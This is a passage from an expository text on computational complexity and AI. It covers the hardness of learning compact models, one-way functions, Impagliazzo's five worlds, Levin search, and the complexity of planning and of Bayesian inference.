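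The exponent matters a great deal for learning because the formulas are long. In the standard translation, a formula has at least one variable for each step of the program, so Aaronson's Shakespeare search, with its 100 million operations, gives a formula with at least 10⁸ variables. At that size, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second, a solver that takes n steps would finish in a tenth of a second, one that takes n² steps in about four months, and one that takes n³ steps in about 32 million years. If a brain simulation took 10²⁰ steps, the computer would need 3,000 years just to read the formula. Gödel asked for a solver that takes n or n² steps, and the claim about AI also depends on a running time close to that.

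With a fast NP solver, a machine could find small models wherever they exist and short plans wherever the model is right. Nobody has such a solver, and without one, even a model close to the smallest can be infeasible to find. *An in-principle super-polynomial quantum advantage for approximating combinatorial optimization problems* (Pirnay, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2022) describes cases in which finding such a model would amount to decrypting RSA messages.

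## How hard it is to find a small model

For a learner without an NP solver, the difficulty of finding a model depends on what the learner has to produce. If it must produce a rule of a prescribed form, or the shortest program that fits the data, the task is often NP-hard. If it only has to predict well, nobody has shown that the task is NP-hard, and the known proofs that it is hard rest on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP, mostly from cryptography.

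### Rules of a prescribed form

Suppose a bank wants to predict defaults with a rule made of three lists of conditions, such as "has no job and rents, or is under 25 and has two loans, or has defaulted before". A customer who meets every condition on at least one list counts as a likely defaulter. Logicians call such a rule a 3-term DNF. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in 1988 that learning rules of this form is NP-hard, as Hirahara recounts in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022).

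The proof turns map colouring into a learning problem. Each country on the map has its own yes-or-no attribute and an example labelled "yes", in which that attribute is false and all others are true. Each pair of neighbouring countries has an example labelled "no", in which both of their attributes are false and all others are true.

If the map can be coloured with three colours, some rule fits these examples. Its red list requires the attributes of all countries that are not red, and the green and blue lists work the same way. If France is red, its example meets the red list, because the only false attribute is France's, which the red list doesn't require. If Spain is blue, the joint example of France and Spain fails every list, because each list requires at least one of their attributes and both are false.

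Conversely, any rule that fits gives a colouring in which each country takes the colour of a list its example meets. If France and Spain took the same colour, their two examples would meet the same list. That list could not require France's attribute or Spain's to be true, or any attribute to be false. Their joint example would therefore meet it too, although it is labelled "no". So a fast way of finding such rules would also decide which maps need only three colours, an NP-complete problem. A PAC learner would do so too, if we drew its examples at random from this set and required an error rate too low to allow even one mistake on it.

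The difficulty disappears if the learner may write the rule in another form. The rule "(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)" is equivalent to eight clauses joined by "and", one for each way of picking one condition from each pair, such as (a or c or e) and (a or c or f). This is a 3-CNF, the kind of formula that appears in 3-SAT, and it is easy to learn. The learner starts with every possible clause of up to three conditions and deletes each clause that some "yes" example violates. The remaining clauses accept every "yes" example, and they also reject every "no" example because they include all the clauses of the true rule. With 20 attributes there are only 9,920 clauses to check.

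A 3-CNF fits the examples of any map, so this method cannot be used to colour maps. The 3-CNF needs one clause for each pair of neighbours, requiring at least one of their two attributes. But learning from this larger class of rules takes more examples. For 20 attributes, an error rate of 5% and 99% confidence, the Occam bound is about 1,400 examples for 3-term DNFs and about 138,000 for 3-CNFs. If these bounds are any guide, the bank can avoid an NP-hard search by collecting about a hundred times as much data.

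For some kinds of rule, finding even a rough approximation to the smallest one is NP-hard. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time, changes state according to a table and outputs "yes" or "no" at the end. Mark Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits a given set of strings labelled "yes" or "no" is NP-hard. In 1989, Pitt and Manfred Warmuth showed that the problem stays NP-hard even if the automaton may have as many states as the smallest possible number raised to any fixed power, such as its cube. Their theorem doesn't rule out an Occam algorithm, though, because the output of such an algorithm may also grow with the number of examples.

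For circuits, the matching question is still partly open. The Minimum Circuit Size Problem is to decide, given the complete table of a function's values and a number s, whether some circuit of size s computes the function. A proposed circuit can be checked quickly against the table, so the problem is in NP. Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Cook, reportedly delayed his paper because he hoped to prove this problem NP-complete. Such a proof has to turn every formula without a solution into a function that needs large circuits, and nobody knows how to construct these functions explicitly. Random functions almost always need large circuits, so a proof that uses randomness has a better chance.

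Hirahara used a randomized reduction to prove that the problem is NP-hard for tables with some blank entries. That version is closer to learning, because a learner sees the function's value on only some inputs. For complete tables, Hirahara and Rahul Ilango gave a proof in 2025 that depends on unproven assumptions.

### The shortest program

The NP question about models is whether some program of at most N bits reproduces the data within K steps. It doesn't restrict the form of the rule. In 1991, Ker-I Ko studied a version in which the program must label every example correctly. He also found a reason why nobody had proved this version NP-hard. Most proofs in complexity theory would still work if every computer had access to the same extra device, and Ko showed that no proof of this kind could establish NP-hardness here. Hirahara found a different kind of proof three decades later.

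The proof starts from the problem of choosing the set of items with the smallest total weight that satisfies as many of a list of conditions as possible, such as "A, or both B and C". For each item, it creates a random key whose length is proportional to the item's weight. Each example contains encrypted pieces of a secret bit, and its label is that bit. Only someone whose keys satisfy the example's condition can recover the bit. A program that predicts the labels must therefore contain a set of keys that satisfies the conditions, and since random keys have no shorter description, the length of the shortest program depends on the smallest total weight of such a set. If each key has 1,000 bits, a program that contains key A has a little over 1,000 bits, and one that contains B and C has over 2,000.

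The theorem covers approximate answers too. It is NP-hard to tell whether a fast program of s bits gets every label right or no program of up to s · n^ε bits, even with unlimited running time, does noticeably better than a coin flip. Here n is the number of bits in each example, and ε shrinks slowly as n grows. The problem is NP-hard even for an algorithm that has the circuit that generates the examples and can therefore draw any number of them.

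Yet Hirahara notes that it is easy to find some rule that fits. In the first case, the labels follow a parity rule, which picks out certain bits of the input and answers "yes" if an odd number of them are 1. Each example gives a linear equation for the unknown choice of bits, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such systems, finds a choice that satisfies them all. For inputs of 10,000 bits, a parity rule takes 10,000 bits to write down, and the Occam bound at an error rate of 5% is about 139,000 examples. If the learner had a 1,000-bit program for the same rule, 14,000 examples would be enough. Finding out whether such a program exists may be infeasible, but a learner with enough data doesn't need one.

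Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, list the settings in which theorists have proved PAC learning NP-hard. Each setting limits the form of the learner's hypothesis, the length of its hypothesis or the number of examples. Without such limits, NP-hardness may be too difficult to prove. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that if such a proof works by asking a learner questions that are all fixed in advance, it would imply a collapse of complexity classes that most theorists think are different.

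### Short rules that no fast learner can find

To show that a learner fails whatever form its hypothesis takes, theorists assume that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes, the operation RSA relies on, is a likely example.

From any one-way function, cryptographers can build a generator that stretches a random string of n bits into 2n bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to turn such a generator into a pseudorandom function with a secret key. To compute the function's value at the input 011, someone with the key stretches it and keeps the left half, because the first digit is 0. They stretch that half and keep the right half, because the second digit is 1, then do the same for the third digit. The first bit of the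 final string is the function's value. Anyone with the key can compute any value quickly. Without the key, no fast algorithm can distinguish the function from a table of coin flips, even if it can look up values at inputs of its choice.

Valiant pointed out in 1984 that such functions cannot be learnable. Suppose that a fast learner could see random examples of a pseudorandom function and produce a hypothesis that is right on 60% of new inputs. We could then use it to test whether an unknown function g is pseudorandom or a table of coin flips:

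1. Pick random inputs, ask for the value of g at each, and give these examples to the learner.
2. Take the learner's hypothesis h, in whatever form it comes, as long as it runs fast.
3. Pick 1,000 new random inputs and count how often h agrees with g.
4. If g is pseudorandom, h will agree about 600 times. If g is a table of coin flips, the old values contain no information about the new ones, so h will agree about 500 times, give or take 16.

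The test is fast and almost never wrong, which contradicts the assumption that no fast test can distinguish the two, so no such learner exists. The argument uses only h's predictions, so changing the form of the hypothesis doesn't help here, although it did with 3-term DNFs. A learner that was right on only 51% of new inputs would also let a fast test distinguish the two, but the test would have to count correct predictions over more inputs.

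With a 128-bit key, the function has a very compact model that runs fast, and the Occam bound requires only about 1,900 examples. Even with that much data, finding the key by trial and error at a billion keys a second would take about 10²² years. An efficient NP solver would find it quickly, because the key is a certificate that can be checked quickly against the examples.

Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that much simpler rules can be just as hard to learn. They used public-key encryption schemes such as RSA, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a private key can decrypt it. With the public key, a learner can make its own examples by encrypting random messages and labelling each encrypted text with the last bit of its message. If it learned to predict the labels of new texts, it could read the last bit of other people's messages, which for RSA is known to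 be enough to recover whole messages. Yet the rule for the label is short, because the private key is short. Kearns and Valiant included some of the decryption arithmetic in the examples, which made the rule simple enough for an ordinary Boolean formula, and they extended the result to finite automata. So if RSA is secure, automata have no Occam algorithm, which Pitt and Warmuth's theorem had left open.

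People designed these functions to be unpredictable, so the theorems do not show that the regularities of physics or language are hard to find. But if one-way functions exist, no fast method can find every compact model.

### When induction is easy on average

One-way functions are the only obstacle to learning, at least in typical cases. To see why, consider a function that takes a random string, runs it as a program for t steps and outputs whatever the program prints. Inverting this function means finding a program that prints a given output. If there are no one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can do this for typical outputs. Given a record of past data, the algorithm picks a program almost at random from all those that print the record, and predicts whatever that program prints next.

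In 1990, Impagliazzo and Levin stated the basic result in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*. They used a version of Solomonoff's probability ξ that counts only what programs print within t steps. They claimed that an efficient algorithm can closely estimate this probability for nearly all data from any efficient source exactly when one-way functions don't exist. They also suggested using it for prediction. They left out the proofs, and few people noticed the work for three decades.

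Later work studied the same connection through program length. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. For most strings of n bits, Kᵗ is close to n, so an algorithm that always answers "n" is usually nearly right. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if the exact value is hard to compute, meaning that for some polynomial p, no efficient algorithm finds it for more than a fraction 1 − 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. The result holds for any polynomial time limit t that is at least slightly larger than n.

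One half of the proof builds a one-way function from the difficulty of computing Kᵗ. The function takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with what the program printed. To find Kᵗ of a string x, someone who could invert this function would try x with ℓ = 1, then with ℓ = 2 and so on, and the first success would give the length of the shortest program. An inverter may fail on rare outputs, but no string is very rare as an output, because its shortest program is never much longer than the string itself. A good enough inverter therefore gives the exact Kᵗ for nearly all strings.

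Liu and Pass (2023), in *One-way Functions and Hardness of (Probabilistic) Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved the equivalence for strings from any source that an efficient algorithm can imitate, not only for random strings, most of which have no pattern to find. Their proof is for a version of Kᵗ in which programs may use random bits.

In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) wrote out the missing proofs from 1990 and used them to derive a general theory of learning. If no one-way functions exist, a single algorithm can learn typical rules from typical efficient sources, even when the labels contain errors, and can imitate the output of a source that changes over time. If one-way functions exist, none of these tasks is possible in general.

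The bound on the algorithm's errors follows from the same reasoning as Solomonoff's bound. If some program of d bits generates the data, a random program has a probability of about 2^(−d) of beginning with those d bits. The true source therefore always has at least that much weight among the candidates, and the total prediction error over any number of steps is at most proportional to d. To predict to within ε of the true probabilities on all but a fraction δ of the steps, the algorithm needs a number of observations proportional to d/(δε²). If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is 1,000 observations per bit of the program, times an unknown constant.

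Noisy labels require a small correction. Suppose the right answer is "yes" two times in three, at random. An algorithm that imitates the source also answers "yes" two times in three, so it is right only 5/9 of the time, or about 56%, whereas always answering "yes" would be right 67% of the time. Taking the majority of many predictions from the algorithm solves this.

The word "typical" matters in these theorems because the running time grows exponentially with computational depth, which is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe a string with a fast program instead of the shortest one. A deep string has a short description that takes a very long computation to unfold, so it may look random to a learner with limited time. But an efficient process almost never produces such a string by chance. The probability that the depth exceeds log₂ t by more than k bits is at most about 2^(−k).

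### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with what theorists can prove. They differ in how hard NP problems are and in what cryptography is possible.

| World | NP problems | One-way functions | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Easy, even in the worst case | None | A learner can find the smallest program for any data |
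| Heuristica | Hard in the worst case, easy on average | None | A learner can learn any small circuit if its examples come from an efficient source |
| Pessiland | Hard on average | None | A learner can learn typical rules, but may be unable to find the shortest program |
| Minicrypt | Hard on average | Exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Pseudorandom functions defeat every fast learner |
| Cryptomania | Hard on average | Exist, and so does public-key encryption | A learner can also fail on examples that it made itself with a public key |

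Leaving aside fast randomised methods, P equals NP only in Algorithmica. P ≠ NP in the other four worlds, but learning is still easy on average in two of them, Heuristica and Pessiland. A proof that P ≠ NP would therefore not settle whether efficient induction is possible. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) calls it a major open question whether P ≠ NP even implies that some NP problem is hard on average.

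Pessiland shows most clearly why the difficulty of finding a model depends on one-way functions. People there can generate hard NP problems, but not hard problems whose solutions they already know. A one-way function would let them do so, because whoever computes the function knows the input that an attacker would have to find. Data from an efficient source resemble the output of such a function, because the process that produced the data is a solution to the learner's problem of finding a model. In Pessiland, efficient sources can't generate hard problems along with their solutions, except by rare accident, so their data are learnable.

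Impagliazzo called this world Pessiland because it has neither general methods for NP problems nor cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest the friendlier name "Learnabilica", and expect it to have precise weather forecasts and good recommendation systems. But they leave open whether anyone could build Hutter's universal agent there. The agent also has to solve optimisation problems to plan its actions, and those might remain hard even if induction is easy.

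Pessiland may also be impossible. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) describes it in terms of estimating the length of the shortest program that gets nearly all labels right. The result depends on ℓ, the number of bits of hint an algorithm needs per example to imitate the source. For a completely random function, ℓ is 1, because one bit of hint provides the label, even though a description of the whole function would be enormous. NP problems are hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to estimate the length within a factor slightly smaller than ℓ. One-way functions exist exactly when it is hard on average even to estimate it within a constant multiple of ℓ.

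Pessiland lies between these two factors, so closing the gap would rule it out. The gap is small, but Hirahara and Nanashima warn that closing it will require new ideas, because the hardness theorem behind their lower factor is probably the best possible of its kind.

Most cryptographers think that we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, and everyday encryption depends on their being right. In either world, a learner can succeed on only some sources. Hirahara and Nanashima's 2025 paper identifies which ones without relying on an unproven assumption. The test is to cut a long sequence into short blocks and encode each one by a short, fast program that may look at all earlier blocks. An efficient algorithm can predict the next bits well if and only if the total length of this code is close to the minimum that the source's real randomness allows. The paper also constructs a universal family of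 algorithms that succeeds on every source that some efficient algorithm can predict, though Hirahara and Nanashima concede that it may be too slow in practice.

### Levin search and the value of experience

Levin described an earlier universal method of this kind in the 1970s, for any problem whose solutions a computer can check. The search runs all programs in parallel but gives shorter ones more time. In round k, it runs every program of length ℓ up to k for 2^(k−ℓ) steps and checks whatever the programs print. A 10-bit program thus gets 1,024 times as many steps as a 20-bit one. If a program A of ℓ(A) bits finds a solution in T steps, the search finds one in about

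2^(ℓ(A)) · T

steps, apart from a modest overhead. Nobody has to know A in advance. If P = NP, Levin search already finds satisfying assignments for 3-SAT formulas in polynomial time, whenever they exist. But if the shortest fast program for 3-SAT has 1,000 bits, the constant factor is about 10³⁰¹.

The same exponential factor limits the search for models. Suppose a program of 40 bits solves a problem in a million steps. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², programs of that length, so Levin search needs about 10¹⁸ steps, which take 35 years at a billion steps a second. If experience with earlier problems has taught the searcher to give this program a probability of 1/1,000 instead of 2^(−40), the search needs only about 1,000 trials, or 10⁹ steps, and takes one second.

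Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, build a theory of learning on this point, which goes back to Solomonoff. In problems with a reliable checker, brute force always finds an answer in the end, so all that a learner can gain from experience is time. They show that, at best,

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D)

where I(h : D) is the information that the solution h shares with the past data D. It is the number of bits by which knowing D shortens the description of h. In the example, experience shortens the description from 40 bits to about 10, and the search becomes 2³⁰, or about a billion, times faster. Every further bit that old and new problems have in common halves the time again.

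Achille and Soatto also show that the logarithm of the speed-up is at most the length of the shortest description of the source that generates the problems. If that description has 20 bits, experience can make the search at most about a million times faster, because an untrained solver could discover the source after about a million trials. They conclude that experience is most valuable when problems come from a complicated source. This is compatible with preferring simple rules. A learner needs less data to trust a simple rule, but the amount of search it can save on later problems depends on how much complexity the problems share.

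Randomness alone brings no such saving. If a machine has to invert a one-way function by brute force, it can guess the first k of n bits and search through the rest. Each run is then 2ᵏ times shorter, but only one run in 2ᵏ succeeds, so the expected work stays the same. If some of the guessed programs run for a very long time, the expected time to succeed by repeated random guessing can even be infinite. Keeping several attempts open and dividing the time among them, as Levin search does, works better.

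The formula gives the largest possible speed-up, and a real training method may achieve much less. To give the right program a probability of 1/1,000, a learner has to discover what its earlier problems had in common, which itself requires finding a model. Sometimes there is nothing to discover, as with secret keys from a good random source. A thousand of them contain no information about the next one, so a solver that has seen them all still has to search from the beginning.

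Levin defined the complexity of a string as the smallest possible sum of the length of a program that outputs the string and the logarithm of the program's running time. This sum is the logarithm of the time Levin search takes. Liu and Pass (2021), in *On the Possibility of Basing Cryptography on EXP ≠ BPP*, proved that this measure too is hard to compute on average exactly when one-way functions exist.

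### Learning from intermediate steps

A learner can save even more if it sees how an answer came about. Suppose a parity rule depends on 10 of 100 input bits. Gaussian elimination finds the rule if all the labels are correct, but fails if some are wrong. A learner that improves its rule gradually gets no sign that it is close. Even when it has found nine of the ten bits, its predictions are right only half the time, because the missing bit flips the answer in half of all cases. It may therefore have to try a large part of the 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of ten bits.

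Now suppose that each example also contains the running result, first for two of the ten bits, then for three, and so on. The learner first searches only 4,950 pairs of bits for the one that gives the first running result. It then searches 98 candidates for the bit that turns the first result into the second, then 97 for the next bit, and so on. In total it tests at most about 5,700 candidates. About twenty examples are usually enough for each step, since a wrong candidate fits each example only half the time.

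In a paper they presented in 2025, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved a similar result for a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Training by gradual adjustment needs a very large number of adjustments to learn parity without intermediate results. If the training data include the intermediate parities, one adjustment is enough. The network can also learn to produce the intermediate parities itself if it can check them against additional data.

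The same idea works for any circuit of moderate size. If the examples show the value at every gate, the learner can learn each gate separately. A gate combines two earlier values in one of 16 ways, so a circuit with 1,000 values has about eight million candidates per gate, and a computer can test them all. If each chosen gate is wrong on at most one input in 100,000, the whole circuit is wrong on at most one in 100. Even pseudorandom functions can be learned this way, since they are unlearnable only as long as their internal steps stay secret.

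Intermediate steps shorten the search because the numbers of trials for each part are added instead of multiplied. A blind search for a 40-bit program takes about 10¹² trials, but if the program consists of four 10-bit parts and the learner can check each part on its own, the search takes only about 4,100. However, somebody has to provide the steps or a way to check them. A pupil gets them from worked examples, and a mathematician from earlier theorems. When the data contain only final results, as with share prices, the learner has to guess the steps as well, and the search can become exponential again.

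## How hard it is to plan and to reason under uncertainty

An agent with a good model of the world still has to decide what to do. How hard this is depends on how the model describes the world, how long a plan can be, whether actions have random effects and how much the agent can see. An algorithm can solve the easiest version of the problem in polynomial time, but no algorithm can solve every case of the hardest version.

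### When a computer can list every state

Suppose the world has 1,000 possible states and the agent always knows the current one. For each state and each of ten actions, a table gives the reward and the probability of every next state. Researchers call this a Markov decision process. A policy for 100 steps picks one of the ten actions for each state at each step, so there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ policies.

A computer can find the best one in about a second by working backwards. With one step left, it picks the action with the highest expected reward in each state and records that reward as the state's value. With two steps left, it adds the average value of the states that may follow to each action's reward, and picks the action with the highest total. Each step takes ten million multiplications (1,000 × 10 × 1,000), so 100 steps take a billion. This method, dynamic programming, is fast because the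 best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the problem is also among the hardest in P, so using many processors in parallel probably can't speed it up much.

A huge number of possible plans therefore doesn't make planning hard. Planning becomes hard when the table is too large to fit in a computer. Fifty yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of fifty doors is open, give about 10¹⁵ states. Planning programs instead use a compact description of how each action changes individual facts. Most theorems on planning measure running time against the length of that description.

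### Plans too long to write down

The classic language for such descriptions is STRIPS, which dates from 1971. A state is a list of the conditions that are true. An operator has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can use it, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. Opening a door might require the robot to be at the door and the door to be unlocked. In STRIPS, nothing happens by chance, and the agent knows the whole state.

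Deciding whether a plan exists is in NP if the plan is short enough to serve as a certificate, and Geffner notes that planning with a fixed horizon is NP-complete. But some plans are very long. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs one at a time and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 64 discs has 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, which would take 585 years to write down at a billion moves a second.

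Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan of any length exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. Limiting the plan to k steps doesn't make the problem easier if k can be a large number, because twenty digits are enough to permit a plan of 10¹⁹ steps. For the problem to be in NP, the number of steps itself has to be polynomial in the length of the description.

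Bylander's proof shows how a computer can find out whether a plan exists using little memory. Fifty conditions give 2⁵⁰ possible states, and the shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2⁵⁰ steps. To find out whether state S leads to state G within 2⁵⁰ steps, the computer tries every state M as a midpoint, checking whether S leads to M, and M to G, within 2⁴⁹ steps each. It does each of those checks the same way, halving the number of steps until it only has to check whether a single operator leads from one state to the other. At any moment it has to remember only about fifty midpoints of fifty bits each, but it may need about 10⁷⁶⁷ checks.

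To prove the other half of the theorem, Bylander turned computations into plans. The conditions record the contents of a computer's memory, and each operator carries out one kind of step the computer can take. A plan then traces the whole computation, so a fast planner could quickly solve every problem in PSPACE. The proof works even if each operator has only two preconditions and two postconditions.

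Planning gets easier if operators can make conditions true but never false. Every useful step then makes a new condition true, so the shortest plan has at most as many steps as there are conditions, which puts the problem in NP. It is still NP-complete, because making one condition true can block an operator that needs it to be false. If preconditions can't require anything to be false either, the agent can apply every available operator until nothing new becomes true, which takes polynomial time.

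Finding the shortest plan can be harder than finding one that works. To rearrange stacks of blocks, an agent can put all the blocks on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up. Finding a plan with the fewest moves is NP-hard, as Bylander reports from earlier work.

A description of a planning problem can also be much shorter than one in STRIPS with its conditions spelled out. For example, a single rule for moving any object from any place to any other covers thousands of separate operators. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, note that planning from such descriptions is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory.

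### Actions with uncertain results

If actions have random effects, even checking a plan becomes hard. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, illustrate this with a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building a castle succeeds with probability ½ if there is a moat and ¼ if there isn't. If the agent digs twice and then builds, it has a moat with probability ¾, so it succeeds with probability

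¾ · ½ + ¼ · ¼ = 0.4375

If it checks for a moat after each dig, stopping when it has one or after three digs, the probability rises to 0.46875. It digs only 1.75 times on average. A plan whose steps depend on earlier results can therefore succeed more often with less work.

The sum for the sand castle is short, but a plan with fifty coin flips can unfold in 2⁵⁰ ways, and its probability of success is a sum over all of them. Littman and colleagues proved that, when the planning problem is described compactly, deciding whether a given plan succeeds with more than a given probability is complete for a class called PP. A typical PP question is whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula, while the corresponding NP question is whether at least one does.

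Finding a plan of limited size is harder still. Littman and colleagues showed that this problem is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems in which one can guess an answer and check it with the help of a PP solver. Their model problem is to set some of a formula's variables so that most settings of the others satisfy it. For example, in the formula "(x or y) and (x or z)", the agent might set x while coin flips set y and z. If x is true, all four outcomes of the flips satisfy the formula, and if x is false, only one does.

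NP^PP lies between NP and PSPACE. It is close to PSPACE in a crude sense, although Littman and colleagues mention early experiments in which random PP problems behaved much like random NP problems. Without a limit on the size of the plan or the number of steps, planning with a compact description and random outcomes is EXP-complete. EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, is provably larger than P, so this form of planning would remain infeasible in the worst case even if P = NP.

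### When the agent sees only part of the state

A doctor sees a patient's symptoms and test results, but not the disease. Likewise, the agent in a partially observable Markov decision process receives observations that depend on the state but don't reveal it, so the best action may depend on everything the agent has observed so far.

Suppose an agent has three actions, receives one of two observations after each, and acts four times. A fixed plan lists four actions, so there are 3⁴ = 81 fixed plans. A policy chooses each action based on the observations so far. It needs one action for the start, two for the possible first observations, four for the possible pairs and eight for the possible triples, or 15 in total, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14.3 million, policies. With ten steps, there are 59,049 fixed plans and about 10⁴⁸⁸ policies. With thirty steps, a single policy contains over a billion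 decisions, so it is too long to be a certificate.

If the agent observes nothing, it can only follow a fixed plan, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that finding the best one is NP-complete, even if the states fit in a short list. In the proof, one clause of a logical formula is picked at random and hidden from the agent. The agent sets the variables one by one and wins if they satisfy the hidden clause. If it could see the clause, it would win every time by satisfying that clause alone. Because it can't, it is certain to win only if its settings satisfy the whole formula.

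With partial observations and a finite horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete. A computer can evaluate the tree of actions and observations one branch at a time, so it needs little memory, but the number of branches grows exponentially. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent most likely couldn't store the results in a form small and fast enough to carry out an optimal policy efficiently. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that for several versions of the problem, there is probably no fast algorithm that guarantees even a policy within a constant factor of the best.

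Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that if the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability. This holds even if the agent observes nothing. A computer can try longer and longer plans and will eventually find one that exceeds the given probability if one exists, but it may never be able to tell that none does. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) uses their result to show that planning with partial observations and an infinite horizon is also undecidable.

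Discounting makes this less serious in practice. If each reward is at most 1 and counts for 10% less with every step of delay, all rewards after the first hundred steps add less than 0.0003 to the total. In principle, a computer can ignore those later rewards and come very close to the best policy by solving a finite problem.

Limiting the size of the policy also makes planning easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that with partial observations and a finite horizon, finding the best policy that has a short description is NP^PP-complete, while finding the best policy of any size is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether policies with limited memory can reach the goal with probability as close to 1 as desired is NP-complete, as the title of *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) states.

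| Description of the world | What the computer looks for | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Listed states, all visible | Best policy | Polynomial time |
| Compact, no chance | Plan of polynomial length | NP-complete |
| Compact, no chance | Plan of any length | PSPACE-complete |
| Compact, with chance | Small plan with a given probability of success | NP^PP-complete |
| Compact, with chance | Policy of any size and length | EXP-complete |
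| Listed states, no observations, finite horizon | Best fixed plan | NP-complete |
| Listed states, partial observations, finite horizon | Best policy of any size | PSPACE-complete |
| Listed states, partial observations, no horizon | Policy with more than a given probability of success | Undecidable |

### Working out probabilities

An agent that sees only part of the state also has to work out how likely each state is, given what it has seen. The usual model for this is a Bayesian network, in which each variable depends directly on a few others. A complete table of probabilities for thirty yes-or-no variables has about a billion entries. If each variable depends directly on at most three others, a network needs at most eight numbers per variable, or 240 in all.

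This compactness has a price. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing probabilities from a Bayesian network is NP-hard. To see why, let coin flips set the variables of a 3-SAT formula, add a variable for each clause that is true when the flips satisfy the clause, and add a final variable that is true when all the clauses are. The final variable has a probability above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. For the formula

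(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or not z)

each clause rules out one of the eight assignments, so the probability is 5/8. The exact probability gives the number of solutions as well as telling whether there are any. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that exact inference is as hard as counting the solutions of a formula, which nobody can do quickly even with an NP solver.

An approximate answer is sometimes easy to get. If the agent wants to know how likely a variable is to be true before it has observed anything, it can simulate the network 10,000 times and count how often the variable is true. This estimate is usually accurate to within one percentage point. But if the agent has made an observation that occurs once in a billion simulations, it needs about a billion simulations to get one that matches the observation.

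Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no fast method avoids this problem in general, unless NP problems are easy. Suppose an algorithm could estimate any such probability with an error below ½, which is barely better than no estimate. In the network for a formula, we could then assume that the final variable is true and estimate the probability that x, one of the formula's variables, is true. If the estimate is at least ½, the real probability is above 0, so some solution has x true. If the estimate is lower, the real probability is below 1, so some solution has x false. We can set x to that value and repeat with the next variable until we have a solution, if there is one.

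Many networks are easier than this. One example is a chain of 100 yes-or-no variables, each depending only on the one before it. A computer can work out the probabilities for the second variable from those for the first, then go on to the third, and so on. This takes 99 short calculations, although the variables have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. Judea Pearl developed a similar method for tree-shaped networks in the 1980s.

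For other networks, the number of operations depends mostly on the treewidth, which is roughly the number of variables that the computation has to handle together. A network with 100 variables takes about 200,000 operations if its treewidth is 10, and about 2 × 10¹⁷ if its treewidth is 50. The probabilities in a network can also make the computation easier. Dagum and Luby later found a fast approximation method for networks in which no probability is close to 0 or 1, as long as the agent has only a few observations.

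### What an NP solver would cover

An NP solver would find short plans in a world without chance. It can also find good small policies under chance and partial observation, if a small error is acceptable. The theorems on chance and partial observation don't rule this out, because they concern exact questions, such as whether a plan succeeds with a probability of more than 0.6.

The trick is to flip the coins in advance. The computer draws a large number of scenarios, each of which fixes the hidden starting state and the results of all chance events. Then it asks the solver:

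Is there a policy of at most 1,000 bits that reaches the goal in at least 57.5% of these scenarios?

This is an NP question, because the computer can check a proposed policy by running it in every scenario. Learning theory's bound for noisy data shows that about 560,000 scenarios are enough to estimate the success rate of every policy of this size to within 2.5 percentage points, with 99% confidence. If some policy of this size has a real success rate of 60%, the solver will therefore find one whose real rate is at least 55%. Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan built a planning method on such fixed scenarios in 2000, but without an NP solver for the search.

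A margin of a few percentage points is too wide for estimating the risk of rare disasters. If a policy involves fifty coin flips and 2²⁰ of the 2⁵⁰ possible sequences lead to a disaster, about one in a billion, a sample of 560,000 scenarios will almost certainly contain no disasters. Stockmeyer's method of estimating counts with an NP solver can handle this case. The computer adds random conditions, such as "an odd number of flips 3, 17 and 40 came up heads", each removing about half of the remaining sequences. After 15 conditions, about 32 disastrous sequences remain, and after 25 there are probably none. By using the solver to check after each condition whether any remain, the computer can estimate the original number of disastrous sequences to within a small factor.

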